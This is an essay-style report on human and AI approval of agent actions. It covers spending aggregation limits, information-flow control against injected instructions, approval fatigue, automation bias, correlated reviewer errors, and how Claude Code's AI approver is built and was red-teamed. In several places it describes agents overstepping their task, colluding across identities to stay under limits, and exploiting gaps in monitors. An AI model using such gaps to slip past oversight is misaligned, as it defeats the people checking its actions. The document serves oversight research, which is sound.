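The purchasing agent needs a check that adds up the day's spending before each purchase. The third purchase would then fail, or go to a person along with the total. The check works even if nobody can tell that any particular purchase is harmful.

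Payment law already uses such limits. EU rules published on EUR-Lex let a payment provider skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but only if the payer's earlier payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A similar US rule for reporting cash, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day.

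A payment total is useful only if the software assigns every payment to the right person or agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents, warns that colluding agents can spread their actions across identities so that each identity stays within its limit. Kurady and colleagues note that keeping more records won't help if the software adds up the wrong ones.

A budget setting may not limit total spending. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing permissions between agents, the budget caps a single authorization, and the protocol leaves other software to add up the spending. Even with a running total, two $90 requests that arrive together can both pass a check against the same remaining $100. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, prevents this by reserving the money as part of the check. It also keeps weekly and monthly totals, because an agent limited only to $250 a day could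 spend $7,500 in a month.

The total can also change after the check. In another of Kurady and colleagues' insurance examples, a manager must see any application with more than $250,000 in past losses. The software checks when the file shows $210,000 and lets it through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the software doesn't check again. Repeating the check just before the final commitment would solve this.

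In a harder case, earlier steps reduce the number of irregularities that determines whether a person reviews the file. For example, an application has four irregularities, and three are enough to require human review. One step corrects an address, another removes an apparent duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy as minor. Only one irregularity remains, so nobody reviews the file, although none of those steps was authorized to determine whether it needed review.

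The database company could have the same problem with its rule against deleting customers who have ordered in the past three years. If the agent first moves a customer's orders to another account because they look like duplicates, the rule no longer protects that customer.

Kurady and colleagues recommend recounting from the original records. This fails if an earlier step deleted those records, and it may fail if the recount relies on a language model that repeats the doubtful judgments in the first count. A limit on totals also doesn't protect the invoice user, since one email with one attachment can do all the harm.

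### Tracking where data came from

The remedy that fits the invoice case is information-flow control, which tracks data from its source to the point where it leaves the system. The software labels data as confidential or untrusted, keeps those labels attached as the agent works, and checks them before an action such as sending an email. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) surveys several such systems for agents, including CaMeL and Fides.

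The check has to include what the action itself will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single command that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. If the software checks only what the agent has read so far, it finds nothing confidential and allows the command.

Labels are also harder to track through a language model than through ordinary software. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that a model may rewrite or summarize a text, or use it to choose a later action. If an agent reads a confidential quote from one supplier and then orders from another, the order may reveal something about the quote even if it repeats none of the quote's wording.

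The cautious solution is to label as confidential everything the agent produces after reading confidential data. But the summary totals come from the raw invoice rows, so this would stop the agent from sending the auditor the totals the user asked for. This problem is known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) study it in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* by simulating teams of agents. Using more agents and confining sensitive tools to a few of them reduced the spread of labels but couldn't prevent it. More agents can also mean many more connections to monitor.

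Someone therefore has to decide when information may leave despite its label. A rule could allow totals but not individual rows, though the total for a supplier with one invoice reveals the amount of that invoice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that human authorization can support such exceptions. The reviewer then gets fewer requests, but they are the ones the rules couldn't settle.

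Kravchenko and colleagues avoid some of these exceptions by having a disposable copy of the agent read untrusted material. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed format, so the supplier's planted instructions would never reach the main agent. Their system completed 64% to 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The copy could still return a false answer in that format.

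Data tracking also works only if someone has stated what must not leave. The invoice user wrote "summary totals only". If the user had said to send the auditor whatever was needed, the software could have traced every row to its source and found no violation. Some harms, such as a slow society-wide deterioration, also build up across many companies, so no single company's records would show the total.

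## Time and attention for each decision

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers took about 22 seconds longer per decision when they saw the agent's full log instead of a short description. A company that wants the better decisions has to pay reviewers for that extra time, and they have to use it to read the log.

The argument for sign-off depends on the reviewer having enough time, but the reviewer also has to pay attention to each request. An employee who must approve 900 deletions an hour has four seconds for each and can't check a customer's order history, however diligent they are. Another employee who has all day to approve 50 deletions may still get bored and approve them without reading them. Hiring a second reviewer would help the rushed employee but not the bored one. Boredom is also harder for the company to notice, because an approval looks the same in the log whether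 or not anyone read the request.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment comes close to measuring attention alone, because anyone who read the harmful request properly should have recognized that it was harmful. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked with an AI agent and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

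Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic's AI approver blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had rejected.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI approver's rate stayed flat. By the earlier formula, human approval early in a session makes up for an agent 1.2 times as harmful as the alternative, but after 50 prompts it makes up for one only 1.05 times as harmful.

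This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If the database company brought in a fresh reviewer every 20 prompts, and its reviewers performed like the testers, their catch rate would rise to about 17% at best.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that, from the first prompt, users have to supervise the agent while trying to get a task done. Each prompt interrupts the task, and approving it is the quickest way back. They also draw on the psychological theory that people make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and reserve slow, deliberate thinking for unusual ones. People don't easily switch between the two in the middle of a task, and a prompt that looks like the previous thirty gives them little reason to switch.

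The experiment has several limits besides Anthropic's commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so it is unclear whether about 14% of people are careful or most people are careful about 14% of the time. In the first case, a company could address the problem by hiring careful people.

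The drop from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers got past 50 prompts or whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If hasty testers got through more prompts, some of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly all the proposed actions were harmless.

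The share of proposals that a reviewer approves is

(1−p)(1−w) + p(1−d),

where w is again the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer rejects. With p at 1 in 1,000 and w at 3%, a reviewer who catches every harmful action approves 96.9% of requests. A reviewer who catches none approves 97.0%. The approval rate therefore says a good deal about w and almost nothing about d.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but only 3% of the prompts for individual actions. The difference suggests that the same users read plans and form an opinion about them. The 39% doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans, since people can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

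How often people turn off prompts is another sign of how they feel about them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules are nearly as broad, such as one that allows anything written in Python. 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

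These users no longer approve each of the agent's actions. They are never asked about the actions their rules cover, so approval fatigue undermines the first premise as well as the fourth. Zhong and colleagues found the same connection in their 290 damage reports. They list user review as a contributing factor in 105, mostly because the user had turned approval off, and conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions.

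Anthropic also looked for actual harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in which the AI approver made the decisions.

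These percentages don't establish that manual approval caused more harm, because they depend on which sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones, with serious harm in 24 of each. If the pipeline flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, including all the harmful sessions, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both kinds were equally safe.

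Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production database may well prefer to approve each command, and serious harm is much more likely there than in a practice project. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

### Careful people who approve without looking

The database company might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a conscientious employee. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They asked how carefully the developers reviewed code that an agent wrote, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, including running destructive commands, changing production settings and reading files that contain passwords.

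Among the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could easily be due to chance. The developers seem to have treated the code as the agent's work and the permission prompts as a formality.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did for six of the seven types of action.

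In these self-reports, 36% of people said they often approved access to the internet and other outside services at a glance, more than for any other type of action. Quick approval is often reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. It is harder to defend when an agent is reading passwords or other sensitive files, which 21% said they often allowed without looking closely.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Another possible explanation is that people who like to check things are more likely to look at diffs.

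Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described their own habits somewhat more favorably. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

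76.6% of them said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible way to use limited attention, but the reviewer has to notice that a request is risky before deciding to read it properly. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved the command even though it was plainly dangerous.

### Reviewers over seven months

An employee who approves deletions for months could change in ways that a single session doesn't reveal. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. They completed 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their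 reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

Yu and colleagues think the reviewers were becoming habituated to AI code. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. A reviewer's own experience with AI code also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. If the agents were improving, one would expect the date to matter more.

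The researchers see the drop in comments as evidence of less effort, but the main alternative explanation is that the code improved and reviewers found fewer faults to comment on. All four agents with enough repeat reviewers to compare received updates that year, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. Telling the two explanations apart would require counting the faults that reviewers missed.

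### Rare harms are easier to miss

If the agent really has improved, the reviewer will see fewer harmful proposals but may also catch a smaller share of them.

In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported experiments in which people searched pictures for a target. As targets became rarer, people became much more likely to miss the ones that did appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner, and they are more likely to dismiss one even when they look straight at it.

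Trained people show the effect too. *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study at an urban hospital, where researchers slipped 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a session where half the scans showed cancer. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* draws on this research to suggest that about half of the cancers missed in screening may go unnoticed because they are rare. It adds that people have little voluntary control over this, so telling radiologists that the job is important doesn't solve the problem.

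People may miss rare targets because their minds wander when there is nothing to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 pictures. The T appeared in half of the pictures for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the pictures, the researchers asked whether the person had just been thinking about something else. They were surprised to find that, in most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare.

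At the database company, the catch rate d may therefore fall when the harmful-proposal rate p falls. Suppose an update reduces p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the employee, now bored, catches 80% of harmful deletions instead of 90%. The residual harm rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, not to the 1 in 10,000 the company would have expected with d still at 90%.

In principle, the loss could exceed the gain. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the employee spotted harmful deletions at the same rates, they would approve 8 harmful deletions in every 10,000 deletions from an agent with a p of 1%, and 11 in every 10,000 from a better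 agent with a p of 0.15%.

This result probably isn't typical, because it requires the reviewer's miss rate to rise faster than harmful proposals decrease. In the game, each illegal item was rare, but illegal items as a group were less rare. In the hospital, rarity may have roughly doubled the share of cancers that radiologists missed, but cancers are at least 50 times rarer in ordinary screening than in the session where half the scans showed one. Making an agent safer would normally still reduce the harm that gets past a bored reviewer, though by less than the agent's own improvement suggests.

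Finding a T among Ls also differs from judging a command. In Yan's study, 7 of the 18 requests went beyond the task, while Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a whole session. Yan's participants caught a much larger share of the bad actions. The prevalence effect would produce a gap in this direction, but the two studies also differed in their participants, their tasks, and how useful the bad actions looked.

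### Planting harmful requests to keep reviewers alert

Airport baggage screening is an example of mass sign-off outside AI. A screener must accept each bag's X-ray image before the bag goes through, and hardly any bag contains a weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, compared with up to 30% for radiologists.

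Many countries respond with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fake gun or explosive into the image of a real bag and tells screeners it is fake once they have spotted it (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Authorities use the system mainly to train and monitor individual screeners, who must retrain if their monthly score falls below a set standard.

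Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. Participants searched 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained a target. When the researchers mixed in another 50 pictures that all had targets, and told participants afterward where the target was, participants found more of the targets in the original 250. The benefit came mainly from making targets seem more common. When people had to look for both Ts and Os, planting one letter did little to help them find the other.

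Other remedies mostly haven't worked. Becker and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers made people wait before answering, or showed them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. The prevalence effect persisted in both. The forced wait is more like a countdown on an "approve" button, which would give the employee more time without making them use it to read.

The company could plant harmful deletions all the time, not only when it measures its reviewer. If 1 in 1,000 of the agent's own deletions is harmful, the company would have to add about 110 planted ones per 1,000 to raise the harmful share to 10%, the lower rate in the letter experiments. This would give the reviewer 11% more work, and the software must never carry out a planted deletion that the reviewer approves. The planted deletions would also need to resemble the agent's real mistakes, including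 any that nobody has noticed yet.

### More actions than people can review

So far, one employee has been reviewing one agent. Suppose instead that a company runs 950 agents for 21 hours, and that each proposes one action a minute, for a total of 1,197,000 actions. Reviewing them at 20 seconds each takes 6,650 hours, which is more than three years of full-time work for one person. To keep up, the company would need about 317 people reviewing at any moment, each covering three agents.

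The result depends heavily on the assumed 20 seconds. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds in total on their 18 requests, or about eight seconds each. The company would need 125 people at that pace, but 611 at the 38.6 seconds that people took with the full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

Even with 317 reviewers, each would answer 1,440 requests in an eight-hour shift. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, each reviewer would see one or two harmful ones a day. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of harmful requests after their first 50 requests, a point these reviewers would reach within 17 minutes.

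The company will therefore have to send people only some of the actions. If a filter passes on 1% of them, about 12,000 requests remain, which take 66.5 hours to review. Three or four people at a time could manage that. If that 1% includes 90% of all the harmful actions, about 9% of the requests that people see are harmful instead of 0.1%, which should make it easier to stay alert. But no one reviews the other 10% of harmful actions.

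*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this trade-off with 125 actions that an agent might propose. In one setting, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending every action to this reviewer lets 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that a filter rates as riskiest lets 42% of the dangerous ones through, including those the reviewer never sees.

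Asking a tired reviewer to approve fewer actions can therefore prevent more harm than asking about every action. Turan stresses that this result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and that the study involved no human reviewers. Turan also labeled about two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, a far higher share than in normal use. The simulated reviewer starts out making no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous actions when they were fresh.

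The little evidence from real people is less encouraging. In a second version of Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, so participants saw only ten requests, seven of which went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who reviewed all 18 actions. In a third version, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules.

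These rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the participants who wrote them approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for those who reviewed every action. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because each participant's rules determined which actions they saw. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone. The participants who wrote rules felt about as much in control as the others.

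## Whether the reviewer's judgment is independent

If 98% of the database agent's deletions are harmless, an employee who approves everything makes the right decision 98% of the time but prevents no harm. The employee's review is useful only when they disagree with the agent for good reason.

Even an attentive employee may not judge the agent's suggestions independently. A suggestion to delete a record can shift what the employee believes about that record. An employee who sees a problem can still have reasons to approve the deletion. If the company hires a second reviewer to catch what the first one misses, both may miss the same mistaken deletions.

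### The pull of the suggestion

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias leads people to follow a system's wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 breast scans on the standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

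| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If resisting a wrong suggestion counts as a catch, even the very experienced group's catch rate would offset only a system less than twice as harmful as the alternative. But the comparison doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 scans without a suggestion, and some of those scans may have been hard to rate even without one.

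*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice, six weeks apart, first alone and then with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. By the earlier formula, a 71% detection rate makes up for a system 3.4 times as harmful as the alternative, while a 39% rate makes up for one only 1.6 times as harmful.

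The AI's false alarms didn't mislead the readers in the same way. On healthy scans that the AI had marked as suspicious, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but two did when the AI displayed three marks with scores of 35% or less. The low scores may have reassured them. The exact figures could easily differ in ordinary screening, because the study had ten readers and a test set full of AI errors. But if the pattern holds for permission prompts, a company that puts warnings on some requests should expect its reviewers to look less closely at the rest.

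Experience seems to help, though it's unclear how much. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study of nine readers. False AI findings cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. In the mammogram experiment, however, very experienced readers clearly did change theirs.

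Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations had deliberate errors in three of the cases. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with errors was probably about twice as large. Untrained doctors might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any.

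The EU's AI Act relies on overseers being aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the law for doing too little about the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

### Anchoring

A suggestion can also influence people who don't accept it outright. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information because it came first. Researchers often measure it by the weight of advice,

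(F − I) / (A − I),

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumor cells, the AI says 60% and the pathologist settles on 50%, the weight is 0.5.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts made such estimates alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's advice. The advice influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and more when time was short. The estimates improved overall, but about 7% of the time wrong advice overturned an assessment that had been correct.

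If an adviser is about as good as you are and makes different mistakes, giving the advice half the weight is roughly the best you can do. Someone who wants accurate cell counts should be happy with this result. A company that relies on sign-off has less reason to be, because its reviewer is there to catch the occasional harmful suggestion, and a reviewer who moves halfway toward every suggestion also moves halfway toward the harmful ones.

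In yes-or-no decisions, the same pull lowers the threshold for saying yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that people who saw a recommendation became more willing to accept but no better at telling correct from incorrect. In this report's terms, both w and d fall. The company would notice fewer wrong rejections and might mistake that for an improvement.

One remedy is to have the reviewer decide before seeing what the agent wants. A permission prompt like "delete record 4417?" already reveals the agent's conclusion. The company could instead show the reviewer ten records, five of which the agent wants to delete, and ask which ones should be deleted. This doubles the number of records to read, and it works only where the options are easy to list, which rules out arbitrary shell commands.

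### Reasons to approve anyway

Rejecting a request usually takes more effort than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this extra effort on 2,784 online workers, who checked whether an AI had copied the right emissions figure from a company's report. Half of them had to enter the correct figure whenever they called the AI's figure wrong. These workers let more of the AI's errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly differed from that of the other half. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. Workers' attitudes mattered more, and those who were skeptical of AI caught more of its mistakes.

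A reviewer may also have much more reason to avoid rejections than the company does. Suppose a harmful deletion costs the company 100 times as much as a wrong rejection. The company then wants the reviewer to reject any deletion with more than about a 1% chance of being harmful. But the reviewer has to spend five minutes explaining each rejection, while approving a harmful deletion leads to an unpleasant hour only if someone traces the mistake back to them, which happens half the time. A reviewer who wanted to minimize their own trouble would reject only deletions with more than a 17% chance of being harmful. They could correctly estimate a deletion's risk at 10% and still approve it. A quota would raise their threshold further, because the time spent explaining rejections would also make the quota harder to meet.

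With most coding agents, the reviewer is the user, who wants the task finished. This isn't always a problem, since users also have good reason to protect their own files. The conflict of interest is worse when the harm would fall on someone else, as when a user finishes a task by approving a database change that causes an outage for other teams.

Having somebody else approve such requests, as many companies do with payments, protects the reviewer from pressure to finish the task. But that person also knows less about the task, which can make them more dependent on the agent's account of what the action is for.

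### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that requiring a reviewer can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveys 41 such policies and argues that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He argues that the policies still make it acceptable to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because a person appears to be in charge, and that if an algorithm then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

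Green gives an example from Detroit, where the police arrested an innocent man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

The people who take the blame may have had little choice. In Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025), Green says that overseers often have many cases to review in little time. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed, found that those without a meaningful choice felt less causally connected to the crash. A company can end up with a reviewer who is formally responsible but doesn't feel responsible while approving actions.

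The best reply is that if the agency would have used the algorithm even without the requirement, a mediocre reviewer still prevents some harm. The call workers in Allegheny County, for example, caught many of the program's errors. A reviewer also gives the people affected somebody who can change the decision. On this view, Green has shown that many reviewers are bad at the job, and the remedy is to improve the job. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* takes a similar approach, accepting that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives and looking for rules that take this into account.

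The reply works when sign-off is added to a system that would be running either way, but not when sign-off is a substitute for alignment. The database company uses its cheap agent only because an employee approves each deletion, so if the employee catches little, the approval process has caused the harm by getting the agent deployed. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should then review both. None of this rules out sign-off for a company that has measured its reviewer's catch rate and found it high enough.

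### Two reviewers who miss the same thing

If one reviewer isn't good enough, a company can require approval from two. Suppose each catches a share d of harmful proposals, so each misses m = 1−d. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss a given harmful proposal with probability m². If d is 80%, that is 4%, so the pair would catch 96%.

In practice the misses are related, because some proposals are harder to judge than others. To include this, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The chance that both miss is the average of the product of the two scores, which equals the product of their averages plus their covariance. The product of the averages is m². The covariance is the correlation r times the variance of a single score, which is m(1−m). The chance that both miss is therefore

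(1−d)² + r·d(1−d).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general version for two reviewers of different quality. For equally good ones, the formula gives these results:

| Catch rate of each reviewer | Both miss, r = 0 | Both miss, r = 0.5 | Both miss, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 90% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% |

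Correlation matters more for good reviewers than for mediocre ones. In the top row, the second reviewer removes 80% of the misses if r is 0 and 40% if r is 0.5. In the bottom row, the reduction falls from 99% to about half. A company that hopes to raise its catch rate from 99% to 99.99% by adding a reviewer therefore needs r to be close to zero.

Automation bias raises r. Two employees who see the same misleading request with the same suggestion attached will tend to err together. Beck and colleagues mention a related problem in data labeling, where researchers have taken agreement between workers as a sign of quality even though the same AI suggestions had influenced all of them.

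The second reviewer also adds wrong rejections. If either reviewer can block a deletion and each wrongly rejects 6% of harmless deletions, together they block up to 12% of them.

The formula treats d as fixed, but people may try less hard when they know somebody else is checking. In 2004, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at nuclear facilities can make them less secure, partly because each guard may relax when there are others.

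In the top row, one reviewer alone misses 20%. If a second reviewer is added and their errors are unrelated, the pair would miss more than that if each slackened to catching less than about 55%. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 69%, which is not a very large drop from 80%. A company can reduce the temptation to slacken by hiding each reviewer's answer from the other, and by planting faults and scoring the two separately, but it can't easily hide that there are two of them.

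### How an AI approver decides

An AI approver isn't affected by boredom, quotas or the wish to go home, but the one in Claude Code is itself a Claude model. The agent can read files, edit those inside the project and do whatever the user's narrower permission rules allow without going through the approver. Most other actions, such as running shell commands or fetching web pages, go to the approver.

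The approver first works out what the action would do. If the agent wants to run a script it wrote, for example, the approver judges the script's contents. It then checks the effect against more than twenty rules against actions such as destroying data, weakening security and bypassing somebody's review, and against a short list of exceptions. Finally, it checks whether the user authorized the action. Anything the agent decided on its own counts as unauthorized, so a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't cover deleting a whole batch of them. A few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked even if the user asks for them.

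Once the approver reaches its limit on blocked actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the run if there is no user to ask. Unlike an employee approving routine prompts, the user will at least know at that point that something may be wrong.

Anthropic designed the approver to be independent of the agent's suggestion. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In Anthropic's tests, showing it this material made it worse at catching harmful actions. But without it, when the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

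Pressure to approve also affects the approver, but through its makers, who accepted that it would wrongly approve more actions so that it would interrupt users less often.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the approver for two weeks with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then improved it, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and Apollo tested it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, so the approver could now make up for an agent about 14 times as harmful as the alternative, up from about 8 times. Some of the attacks in the second test were new to Anthropic. Among these, the approver now caught about half of those it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. On the 52 real cases described earlier, an earlier version missed 17%.

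In another outside test, all 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions failed while the approver was on. This is weak evidence about the approver, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

### Models that share mistakes

When one Claude model proposes an action and another approves it, the two may have the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) tested nine language models as graders of other models' answers. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One grader marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of a larger model's, although the larger model did clearly better on a version of the test with an answer key.

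Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, but the researchers don't know why.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation (r) of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of one model on forecasting questions, and 0.40 between different models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google correlated even more strongly, at 0.74 to 0.82, but some of the models had probably seen answers to some of the questions in training. Suppose a company uses two AI approvers that each catch 89% of harmful actions. If their errors were unrelated, the pair would catch 98.8%. With an r of 0.40, it would catch about 95%, and with an r of 0.68, about 92%. The correlations could be quite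 different for dangerous commands.

Buying the second approver from another developer helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. In one version, they read the verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the activity, this share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs. On these results, a company should care more about how good the second approver is than about who made it. But individually, these models seem to have accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims. Correlation would matter far more for approvers that miss only 1%.

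People make different mistakes from models, which is an argument for keeping a human reviewer. In Anthropic's comparison of the 1,053 testers with an AI approver, the correlation between human and AI misses works out to only about 0.09. But the testers caught so little that adding them to the AI approver would have reduced its misses only from 116 to 110.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. The database company could ask two approvers whether a customer is active, and later whether the same customer is inactive. If both approvers say yes both times, they must have made the same mistake. But the test doesn't detect the error if both consistently say that an active customer is inactive.

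### The approver has to be aligned instead

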